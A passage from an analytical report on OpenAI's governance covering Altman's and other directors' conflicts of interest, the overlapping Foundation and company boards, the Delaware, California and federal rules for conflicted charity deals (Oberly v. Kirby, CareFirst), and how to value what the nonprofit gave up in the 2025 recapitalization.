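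The investigation would be more convincing if OpenAI had released a written report of it. But the critics' concern does not depend on who was right about Altman, because the staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's readiness to hire them forced the reversal. A board that refused a conversion could face the same pressure, since employees and investors stand to gain from one. Its position would be somewhat stronger than the 2023 board's, because it would only have to leave the existing structure in place. Refusing would still be hard when investors have made new money conditional on a change, as SoftBank did before the 2025 recapitalization.

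### Altman's outside holdings

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had been troubled by how little they knew about his investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The new board then created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, but OpenAI disclosed no details of its work. In the letter, sent to Altman on 8 May 2026, the House committee raised possible conflicts of interest and requested a briefing and all of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015.

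Four days later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported that, as of 31 December 2025, the holdings included $1.7 billion in the fusion power company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Altman had by then sold his Reddit shares, which were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024.

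OpenAI's defence rests on disclosure and recusal. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was based on the time limit for suing, so it did not settle whether the recusals were adequate.

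Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. When the companies signed an energy agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides", he said, and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were exploring a larger deal.

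The House committee's letter also cites reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Private investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion, which would make Altman's $1.7 billion stake about 31 percent of the company. At the proposed valuation, that share would be worth about $11 billion, so the investment would have raised the paper value of his stake by more than $9 billion. Forbes estimated his whole fortune at $4 billion, so a gain of that size would make his interest material under any of the tests.

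Recusal from the vote would address only part of that conflict. A director who proposes and recommends a deal may influence his colleagues before he leaves the room. Altman's account of the 2024 agreement might satisfy *Weinberger*'s rule of full disclosure or complete withdrawal if he told the board everything relevant, but the public evidence does not establish that he did.

Molo accused Altman of an "obvious conflict" in leading negotiations for a content partnership that OpenAI and Reddit announced in May 2024. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had other people in the room. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". By his own description, though, he took part in the negotiations and left the final approval to others, which is less than what most people mean by recusal.

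**Cerebras.** OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras has attracted more attention than Helion, although Altman's reported interest in Cerebras is far smaller. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Altman invested in Cerebras in its early years and explored a partnership with it as early as 2017. Cerebras reported in its May 2026 prospectus that it had signed an agreement with OpenAI in December 2025, about two months after the recapitalization. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest and received a warrant to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing if it met certain conditions. Cerebras also agreed not to sell some products to named competitors of its customers.

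Early reports, such as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), put the contract at more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of computing power. Gardizy and Pau's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* later put it at more than $20 billion, and Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) also gives $20 billion. At $20 billion, the contract was worth about 39 times Cerebras' 2025 revenue of $510 million, so anyone who owned shares in the company had good reason to want it.

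The court exhibit valued Altman's Cerebras stake at $3.2 million, less than a tenth of one percent of his estimated fortune. Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* reports a much larger paper gain after Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026. The exhibit is the better evidence, but its valuation predates the listing. Under the test in *Orman v. Cullman*, even a gain of tens of millions might not be material to someone with $4 billion. OpenAI also benefits from any rise in Cerebras's value. Its warrant would be worth about $6.2 billion at the offering price of $185 a share if every condition were met. The contract may therefore have been good for OpenAI, but disinterested directors should still have made that judgement.

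### Other directors' businesses

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civic and advocacy groups, asked California's attorney general to investigate the Cerebras contract. It named Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo as investors in the chipmaker, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). If that is right, D'Angelo is in a similar position to the hypothetical Marsh, who had no equity in the lab but owned part of its chip supplier. The claim about D'Angelo doesn't include an amount, so it is impossible to judge whether the stake would sway him.

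Taylor's main outside interest is Sierra, a company he runs that builds customer-service chatbots using OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy scorecard, notes that Sierra is also an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Taylor therefore has an obvious conflict if the board discusses what OpenAI charges such customers or whether it should compete with them. The conflict matters less to a decision about how many shares the Foundation should receive, unless the outcome would change Sierra's terms. Nobody has published how much business the two companies do with each other, so the strength of the conflict is uncertain.

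Financial ties between colleagues can also matter. According to the House committee's letter, Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman is no longer a director, but if he were, a judge might well treat those holdings as a material relationship when the board voted on a deal that benefited Altman.

### The board in late 2026

The Foundation had eleven directors in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes all of them except Altman as independent. Nine also sat on the company's board: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attended that board as non-voting observers.

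Ogunlesi, who joined in January 2025, runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock (OpenAI, 2025). Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who leads the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Their experience would help a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but it does not help separate the charity from the company.

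Christiano's appointment in September 2026 separated the two boards slightly. The MOU, the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI's nonprofit, required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees model releases. Kolter holds that chair, and Christiano joined the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also keeps an advisory post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Its announcement does not address whether he kept any equity from his years as an employee, which would be worth knowing before a vote on the value of the shares.

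### Who decides that a director is independent

Under the MOU, a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or members of management. They must also have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", though the board itself determines whether a director meets this second condition.

A strict reading of "could compromise" would exclude more people than Delaware's 2025 definition of a disinterested director, which excludes directors whose interests would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. But the MOU has no dollar limits, no waiting period for former employees and no express rule about relatives. It also sets no independence quota for the Foundation's board, which appoints the PBC's directors.

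Self-assessment is fairly normal, since stock exchanges also rely on it, but the exchanges set numerical limits that disqualify some directors whatever their colleagues think. The MOU automatically disqualifies only employees and managers. An exchange listing would apply the numerical limits to directors whom OpenAI Group calls independent. It would also trigger Delaware's presumption for listed companies, which would make some later challenges harder.

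The finding makes a large difference to OpenAI. In September 2026, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Nubank (Vélez) and BNY (Vince) are also customers, and Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. All six sit on the PBC's board, which has nine members. OpenAI counts eight of the nine as independent. If every one of those ties disqualified a director, only three would be, two short of a majority.

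Examining each relationship would be better than relying on either count. A bank can buy AI services without its chief executive having much reason to favour OpenAI. The NYSE's 2 percent limit would let a bank with $10 billion in revenue pay OpenAI up to $200 million a year, but a software company with $100 million in revenue could pay only $2 million. Taylor and D'Angelo, whose companies' products depend on AI models, may therefore be closer to the limit than Vélez and Vince. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard the board uses, the names of the directors who meet it and the membership of the committees that the MOU reserves for independent directors.

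| Directors | Status rules | Personal interest in a deal | Duties to both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, chief executive | Not independent, because he is an employee | Material in deals with Helion; depends on size and terms elsewhere | Yes |
| Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince, who run other businesses | Not employees; under exchange rules, the result depends on payments between their firms and OpenAI | Possible where a decision affects their own firms or investments | Yes |
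| Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman | Probably independent on the public facts | None in Not For Private Gain's count | Yes |
| Kolter and Christiano, nonprofit only | Probably independent; Christiano left OpenAI's staff more than three years ago | None in Not For Private Gain's count for Kolter; for Christiano, any retained equity would matter | No, although both observe PBC meetings |

The table omits friendship and gratitude because little about them is public. Assessing them would require the kind of director-by-director inquiry that Delaware judges conducted in *Sandys* and *Marchand*.

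### One group of people on two boards

OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". There is a reasonable case for this. Directors who sit on the company's board learn about its products, finances and problems first-hand, while a separate charity board might learn only what management chose to pass on. In an emergency, people who already know the facts can use the Foundation's powers quickly. The two organisations also have the same stated mission, and on safety and security matters the PBC's directors must consider only that mission.

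The argument from information is weaker than it appears, because Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings without voting, and the MOU entitles the SSC's chair to everything the PBC's directors regularly receive. Other Foundation directors could have the same arrangement. Speed is a better argument, especially for safety decisions, but it is weaker when the Foundation is negotiating over money or its own rights and has time to get separate advice.

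The shared mission does not remove the financial conflict either. The Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the recapitalization closed. Suppose it asks for $100 million worth of computing power under the MOU, which promises it free services from the PBC. Through its shares, the Foundation bears about $26 million of the cost, and the other shareholders bear about $74 million. A dual director should want the Foundation to get what its mission requires, but also has to consider the shareholders who would pay for most of it. The MOU gives the Foundation's board the final decision on such requests, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the PBC.

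The same nine people can also both request consent and decide whether to grant it. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its stated mission or, in most cases, create new shares with the right to vote on directors. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest and argues that OpenAI was never likely to put the mission first under it. That prediction goes too far, since dual directors can refuse a proposal and the Foundation can appoint different people, but the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board cannot outvote the nine who serve on both.

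The MOU requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It does not require them to recuse themselves when the interests of the Foundation and the PBC conflict. If they all recused themselves, only Kolter and Christiano would be left to negotiate for the Foundation.

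## How a conflicted board can validly approve a deal

A charity's deal can be valid even when its directors have a conflict of interest. Otherwise OpenAI could hardly have changed its structure, since nearly every director of the nonprofit was also going to sit on the new company's board. Judges look at who made the decision and how they made it, and give it more or less deference accordingly.

### How the process sets the standard of review

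The standard of review is how closely a judge examines directors' decisions. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes three levels in Delaware. Under business judgment review, a judge does not second-guess informed directors who had no conflict. Enhanced scrutiny applies in some recurring situations where directors face potential conflicts. Entire fairness applies where directors had actual conflicts and no disinterested, independent majority made the decision. The directors must then prove that both the process and the price were fair. The burden of proof matters a lot in a dispute over an AI lab's value, because the evidence will often be uncertain, and the side with the burden loses when it is.

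An ordinary company with a conflicted board can avoid entire fairness review if either unconflicted directors or informed, unconflicted stockholders approve the deal. The stockholders' vote is a useful check because they are deciding about their own money. A charity has no stockholders, and in many charities the directors are the only members.

In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court gave the attorney general the stockholders' role. The attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries and can ask a court to examine any conflicted deal that no independent committee has approved. The court reasoned that if the attorney general does nothing, this effectively ratifies the deal on the beneficiaries' behalf. The attorney general objected that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that the same official would have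 to enforce a complete ban on conflicted deals.

Approval by an independent committee also protects a charity's directors less than it protects a company's. The court wrote in a footnote that it would review a charity committee's approval more closely, although the attorney general would then have the burden of proof. If the deal clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets, the approval would be beyond the corporation's powers and would not bind it. Delaware's 2025 amendments may have reduced the closer review, but only for complaints about conflicts of interest.

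### The procedure in order

**Disclosure** comes first, before anyone negotiates. Each director should list in writing any personal gain from the deal, including a seat, fee or shares in the new company, and any ties to other people who would gain.

The charity must then exclude the conflicted directors from the negotiations and from its own board's vote. In *Oberly*, two directors of the Kirby family's foundation skipped the meeting at which the other company's board approved the deal, but voted for it as directors of the foundation. The court called their absence legally irrelevant, because they could still have favoured the other company at the foundation's expense.

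The remaining directors form a **special committee**, which needs the power to refuse the deal. Delaware's 2025 amendments expressly require this power only for deals with a controlling stockholder, so a charity should write it into the resolution that creates the committee. Somebody also has to bargain for the party whose interests are at risk. Delaware Litigation's *Merger Saved Corp from Bankruptcy but Board Still Breached Duties* (2006) describes a merger in which nobody had negotiated for the minority common shareholders. The court found this more disturbing than the general informality of the talks.

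The committee hires its own lawyers and bankers, whose fees should not depend on closing. A banker who earns 0.5 percent of a $20 billion deal receives $100 million if the deal closes and nothing if the committee rejects it. A fixed fee removes this incentive to favor the deal, though a banker who hopes for later work from the company still has a reason to please it.

Next, the committee **tests the alternatives**, including keeping the present structure. An auction can help, but only if the bidders compete on equal terms. In *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989), two bidders were competing for the publisher Macmillan. One was the buyout firm KKR, whose plan would have given Macmillan's managers a stake in the company. Macmillan's chief executive secretly told KKR what the other bidder had offered. The board did not know about the tip, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against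 an agreement giving KKR an option on some of Macmillan's assets.

Finally, the committee **records its reasons** at the time, including any disagreement.

| Step | What a reviewer should ask to see | What a sham version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Signed statements, dated before talks began | One line in the minutes saying that directors disclosed any conflicts |
| Exclusion | Attendance records, and messages between excluded directors and the negotiators | A director argues for the deal, then leaves the room for the vote |
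| Special committee | The resolution that created it and the dates of its meetings | The committee starts work after others have settled the price, and can only comment |
| Lawyers and bankers | Engagement letters showing who chose them and what they earn if the deal fails | The chief executive picks the banker, who earns most of the fee at closing |
| Alternatives | A costed comparison with the present structure, other funding and other buyers | Management supplies one alternative, which it has designed to look bad |
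| Record | Minutes, drafts and valuation papers from the time | Lawyers write down the reasons after a regulator asks for them |

### *Oberly v. Kirby*

The Kirby foundation's directors skipped several of these steps and still won. Because the directors held so much Alleghany stock, federal tax law limited the foundation to 2 percent of the company. The foundation owned 15 percent and had until 1986 to sell the excess. A tax rule at the time let Alleghany pay for the shares with American Express stock without owing capital gains tax, which saved Alleghany about $26 million.

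Fred Kirby was president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany. He considered hiring an investment banker for the foundation but gave the job to its long-time lawyer, Harry Weyher, who had no authority to look for other buyers. Alleghany hired Merrill Lynch, which wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell. Weyher wanted a premium because Alleghany would save so much tax. After several weeks they agreed to exchange the shares at market prices. The foundation's block was worth roughly $86 million at Alleghany's 1985 price of about $77 a share.

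Delaware's attorney general joined a lawsuit that Kirby's siblings had brought over control of the foundation, and challenged the swap. He asked the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control, and to order a banker's opinion that those directors could use to judge the price. He did not ask it to undo the swap. He also argued that the court should apply trust law, which virtually prohibits self-dealing by trustees. The court refused, reasoning that corporate law came with the founder's choice to set up a corporation.

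All four directors had a conflict, so no independent committee was possible, and the court applied the entire fairness test. On process, it found that Weyher had bargained hard and won a real concession, since Merrill Lynch at first had authority to buy only at a discount. On price, it compared the swap with the foundation's other options. A large public sale would have pushed the price down and brought registration costs, and a private buyer would have wanted a discount for having to hold the shares for two years. The court held that any price above the next best alternative was fair. The foundation had no right to a share of Alleghany's tax savings, because the relevant value was what the stock was worth in the foundation's hands. The court also thought a banker's opinion would have cost a lot and changed nothing.

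The decision is of limited help to the directors of an AI charity because the foundation's situation was different. Alleghany's shares had a public market price, and federal tax law gave the foundation a strong reason to sell by a fixed date. Control of an AI lab has no market price, and a charity that has it can usually keep it, so the charity's best alternative to a deal may be to do nothing. Measuring what control is worth to the charity might even raise the price, because control over how a lab develops AGI could be worth more to a charity with that mission than to an investor who only wants profits.

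The court in *Oberly* also warned that Delaware judges have the power and the duty to remove a faithless director of a charity, and that approving an unfair deal would seriously call a director's fitness into question.

### California's approval routes

In section 5233, the California Legislature gives a charity three ways to protect a deal that involves an interested director:

1. The attorney general or a court approves it, before or after it happens.
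2. The board approves it in advance, knowing the material facts, by a majority of all directors then in office without counting the interested directors' votes. The charity must have entered the deal for its own benefit, and the terms must have been fair and reasonable to it. The board must also have found, after a reasonable investigation, that reasonable effort would not have produced a better arrangement, or this must in fact have been true.
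3. A committee approves it by the same standards because waiting for the full board was not reasonably practicable. The board must then ratify it at its next meeting by the same majority.

A committee is therefore only a stopgap in California, but the usual solution in Delaware. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* advises boards to document that they established every fact the second route requires. It also reports that California's attorney general applies the state's self-dealing rules to out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. A Delaware charity could dispute that, but if it wants the attorney general's cooperation, it has good reason to follow both states' rules.

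Disclosure also shortens the time for challenging the deal. Under the California Attorney General's regulations, once the charity files written notice of the self-dealing, suits must be brought within two years of that filing, instead of the attorney general's usual ten years.

### The federal tax on excess benefits

Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code penalises insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. It applies to "disqualified persons", meaning people who have had substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, their close relatives, and companies they control. The IRS's *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002) contains the detailed rules.

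Suppose a charity's chief executive receives shares worth $100 million for work worth $60 million. He owes a tax of 25 percent of the $40 million excess benefit, or $10 million. If he does not repay the excess with interest in time, he owes another 200 percent, or $80 million. A director who knowingly approved the payment owes 10 percent, but the combined tax on everyone who did so is capped at $20,000 per transaction. The tax therefore gives directors hardly any reason to make sure the terms are fair, although it gives the executive a strong one.

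A board can make it harder for the IRS to collect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2003), pay is presumptively reasonable, and a transfer of property is presumptively at market value, if three conditions hold:

- People with no conflict of interest approved the terms in advance, and nobody with a conflict was part of the approving body.
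- They obtained and relied on suitable data about comparable pay or prices.
- They documented their reasons by their next meeting or within 60 days of the final decision, whichever was later.

The definition of a conflict covers directors who do each other favours, so someone whose pay the chief executive will approve cannot approve the chief executive's pay. The IRS can still overcome the presumption by showing that the comparisons were poor. That could be fairly easy for shares in an AI lab, because few transactions are comparable. The presumption also does not help directors show that a deal serves the charity's mission. If the charity gives too much to an outside investor with no influence over it, section 4958 may not apply, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness Procedures* warns that the payment may still be a prohibited private benefit.

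### Ten directors, nine of them joining the new company

Suppose a Delaware charity that operates in California has ten directors and plans to move its AI lab into a new company. Nine of the directors will join the new company's board for substantial fees and shares. If this gives each of them a material interest, only the tenth, Okafor, is free to vote.

| Rule | What approval requires | Is Okafor enough? | Smallest change to the board that would work |
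|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 144 after 2025 | Where most directors have a conflict, approval or a recommendation from a committee of at least two disinterested directors | No | Add one unconflicted director |
| California, section 5233 | Six of ten directors in office, not counting the nine | No | Five of the nine give up their interests, or five unconflicted people replace them |
| Federal presumption | An approving body in which nobody has a conflict | Possibly, if state law allows a committee of one | None |

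Adding directors is a slow way to satisfy the California rule, because enlarging the board also raises the number of votes needed. Eight new directors would bring the board to eighteen members, with nine unconflicted votes when ten are needed, so the charity would have to add nine. It would be quicker for five of the existing directors to turn down their seats at the company. But a director who gives up a seat in March and accepts it again in June was never really free of the conflict, so a reviewer should ask for a written promise not to join the company for several years.

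If the company paid the nine nothing, California's section 5234 on shared directors would probably apply instead. Okafor's single vote would still not be enough, but according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, the deal can stand if it was "just and reasonable as to the corporation" when the board authorised it.

Adding new directors solves the problem only if the nine current directors do not choose them. Okafor could nominate them, and the attorney general could check their ties before they join. They would also need time to learn the business. If the deal requires a members' vote and the directors are the members, the nine would get a second vote on it. The charity should therefore agree in advance that the deal cannot proceed if the committee rejects it.

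If no directors will step aside and no suitable new directors are available, the charity can ask a court or California's attorney general to approve the deal. It can also go ahead and prepare to prove entire fairness later, as the Kirbys did, but doing so to keep nine board seats is a large risk in a transaction worth billions.

### CareFirst and WellPoint

CareFirst's board did much more on paper than the Kirbys did. CareFirst was a nonprofit that owned the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. Its board hired consultants (Accenture), an investment bank (Credit Suisse First Boston) and lawyers, and invited two companies to bid. In November 2001 the board agreed to convert CareFirst to a for-profit company and sell it to WellPoint, a for-profit insurer from California, for $1.3 billion in cash and stock. In January 2003 the parties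 changed the price to $1.37 billion, all in cash.

Maryland law allowed the sale only if the state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, found it in the public interest. He had to consider whether the board had been diligent, whether conflicts had been disclosed and whether the price was fair. His office took more than 100 hours of testimony, reviewed over 85,000 pages and obtained ten expert reports, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003). He refused the application on 5 March 2003.

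The report faulted the decision to sell as well as the sale itself. Accenture had told the board in 1999 that CareFirst's growth strategy mattered more than its nonprofit status, and the directors had discussed losing that status very little. CareFirst's Maryland insurer was founded to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". The bankers advised that CareFirst lacked the capital to continue as it was, but the investment firm Blackstone concluded that it could meet its capital spending needs. CareFirst made a profit of $104 million in 2002, up 13 percent, according to the preamble to a law that the Maryland General Assembly later passed. ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003) reported that Larsen said the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company".

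OpenAI had a stronger argument than CareFirst for needing outside capital, because computing power is expensive. A reviewer should still test such a claim as Larsen did, by asking what the charity's mission requires and whether a less drastic change could pay for it.

The auction was also weak. The board received formal legal advice on its duties only in February 2001, the month it invited bids from WellPoint and a rival, Trigon, and it had no formal valuation of CareFirst beforehand. The report found that CareFirst treated the bidders differently, and that its emphasis on getting seats on the buyer's board may have affected the price. The auction "seemed designed to end in a tie", and CareFirst relied on the regulators to set the price. A Maryland General Assembly summary puts the independent valuations at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, so even the higher offer was $330 million to $430 million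 too low.

Larsen found that CareFirst's executives would have made $119 million from the merger, according to CNS Maryland's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). He concluded that the original pay arrangement "clearly and blatantly" broke the state's ban on passing a charity's assets to its officers, and that the retention bonuses broke a separate ban on bonuses. He also found that the board had failed to appreciate its own investment bank's conflict of interest. Professional advice is weak evidence of a good process if the board has not checked what its advisers and managers stand to gain.

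WellPoint gave up on the CareFirst deal in April, ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) reported. The Maryland General Assembly then passed a law declaring that a conversion was not in the public interest and ordering the removal of ten directors by December. The law also banned a conversion for five years, regulated pay and created an oversight committee. After a dispute over CareFirst's right to use the Blue Cross Blue Shield trademark, a settlement reduced the number of Maryland directors to be replaced from ten to five, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*. In October, the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner told CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, arguing that Maryland could not control the District's insurer.

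*Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, describes the refusal as an important precedent after almost a decade of Blue Cross conversions across the country. The refusal depended heavily on Maryland's statute, though, which let Larsen block the deal before it closed and demand the documents that showed how the board had reached its decision. In *Oberly*, by contrast, the attorney general was in court years after the swap.

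### What is known about OpenAI's approval in 2025

OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers for the recapitalization and approved the terms unanimously, after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general. It does not say whether a special committee negotiated for the nonprofit, whether any director stepped aside or whether the nonprofit had its own lawyers. It also does not name the advisers or explain how their fees worked.

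The unanimous vote offers little reassurance because every director except Zico Kolter was due to join the company's board. If those future seats counted as conflicts, only one director would have been unconflicted, too few for a Delaware committee, as in Okafor's case. OpenAI could answer that a seat on the company's board did not compromise anyone because the Foundation would control the company and share its mission. A judge who accepted this might apply business judgment review to the directors who had no other stake in the deal. A judge who followed *Weinberger* more closely would probably want proof that the deal was fair.

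The nonprofit's board had used recusal before. Shivon Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote on a proposed energy supply agreement with it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She still thought the deal was an outlier. Her testimony does not establish what the board did in 2025.

The most direct public criticism of the 2025 process came from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in the 2025 recapitalization without adequately evaluating what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion rested partly on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion and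 asked whether lack of money prevented it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. He was right that a large stake does not prove a fair exchange, but he did not establish how much more the nonprofit would have received through a better process.

The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. That partly makes up for any weakness in the board's process, and under *Oberly*, Delaware's decision not to challenge the deal comes close to ratifying it on the beneficiaries' behalf. But an official who reviews a finished proposal can't easily tell what a tougher negotiator would have obtained. OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty, without revealing anything about its technology, by publishing the resolution that approved the deal, a record of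 who took part, and its advisers' engagement letters.

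## Pricing what the nonprofit gives up

A careful process makes a fair price more likely, but it doesn't prove the price was fair. To judge that, someone has to value what the charity gives up and compare it with what the charity receives. This is unusually hard for an AI lab because most of its value lies in profits it might earn many years from now.

### What there is to value

OpenAI's nonprofit had two claims to money before the recapitalization. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit received a capped equity stake in 2019 in exchange for its assets, in addition to its right to the residual, meaning all profits above everyone's caps. The nonprofit also controlled the business and could use its technology.

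| What the nonprofit had | What happened to it in October 2025 | One way to value it |
|---|---|---|
| Capped equity stake | Exchanged for ordinary shares | Prices that investors paid for similar stakes |
| Residual above the caps | Ended, in return for ordinary shares and a warrant | Forecasts weighted by probability, or option pricing |
| Control | Largely kept, through Class N stock | The extra amount a buyer would pay for control |
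| Access to technology | Kept, under a contract with the PBC | What an outside customer would pay for the same access |

Valuations usually start from the latest funding round. If investors pay $10 billion for 2 percent of a company, the company has a headline valuation of $500 billion. That price is evidence of the company's value because investors risked their own money, but it is the price of a small holding and a poor guide to the value of claims that pay out differently from ordinary shares.

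An appraiser can also forecast profits and discount them, because money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $250 billion received in twenty years is worth about $37 billion now, and at 15 percent, about $15 billion. Nobody can say with confidence which rate is right for an AI lab, so two honest appraisers who agree on the profits can still differ by more than half on what they are worth today.

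The residual was the hardest of the four to price. It resembled a call option, which pays nothing below a set price and a dollar for every dollar above it. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $1 trillion of a company's value, and the nonprofit gets everything beyond that. If the company has a 50 percent chance of being worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is $500 billion and the residual is worth nothing. If it has a 5 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is still $500 billion, but the residual is worth $450 billion. The residual's value therefore can't be worked out from a headline valuation alone, because it depends on the chance of an enormous success, about which there is very little evidence.

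Control is easier to value in OpenAI's case because the nonprofit kept most of it, and a charity should not expect payment for control it keeps. But under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board may give up that control by relinquishing the Class N stock. If it does, the nonprofit will need a new valuation and a separate payment, since the shares it received in 2025 did not compensate it for losing control.

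Access to OpenAI's technology is also worth money. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft secured access through 2032 as part of the same set of deals. The Foundation gets access for free, but only to what it reasonably needs for its mission, and under arrangements that preserve the value of the intellectual property. It probably could not license the models to a competitor, for example. This right is worth much less than the ownership the nonprofit had before it moved its intellectual property into the partnership in 2019.

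That earlier transfer affects every later calculation. If the independent valuation behind it was too low, the nonprofit entered the 2025 negotiations with too small a claim, and an appraiser who asked only whether the 2025 exchange was fair would not have noticed the error.

### What a fairness opinion certifies

Boards often ask an investment bank for a fairness opinion before they approve a large deal. This is a letter stating that the price is fair to one party "from a financial point of view" as of a particular date. The bank normally estimates a range of values by several methods and checks whether the price falls inside it.

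The range can be very wide. A bank that values a charity's claim at between $90 billion and $160 billion can call either $95 billion or $130 billion fair. In its letter, the bank doesn't certify that the charity got the best price available or that the directors bargained hard. Banks also generally rely on management's forecasts without checking them independently. This is a particular problem in a conversion because managers who expect shares in the new company may gain if the charity accepts a smaller stake. A cautious forecast of distant profits would reduce the value of a residual claim much more than the value of ordinary shares.

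Nor does a fairness opinion cover whether the exchange serves the charity's mission.

Delaware's attorney general retained Moelis & Company, an investment bank, as her financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice says she wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology, which is more than a standard fairness opinion covers. A bank hired by the attorney general also has less reason to please OpenAI's management than one hired by the company. But the announcement gives no range of values, method or forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit's shares were near the top or bottom of Moelis's range. California's agreement not to object also relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

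### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later and said the organisation was not for sale.

The bid came while OpenAI still planned for the nonprofit to give up both control and its claim on profits, so an outsider's price for the two together was useful evidence of their value. It became less useful in May, when OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid irrelevant for that reason. They had a point about the control premium, but the bid was for everything the nonprofit owned, including its right to profits above the caps, which it was still going to lose.

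Musk's $97.4 billion bid is an unreliable measure of the nonprofit's value for other reasons too. He was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor, xAI, so he might have overbid to acquire or obstruct a rival. A board is also free to refuse a high bid from someone it doesn't trust with the mission. The Foundation eventually received shares worth about a third more than the bid and kept control. Part of that difference reflects the rise in OpenAI's valuation between February and October, so the difference does not show how well the nonprofit's side negotiated.

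### The shares and the warrant

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

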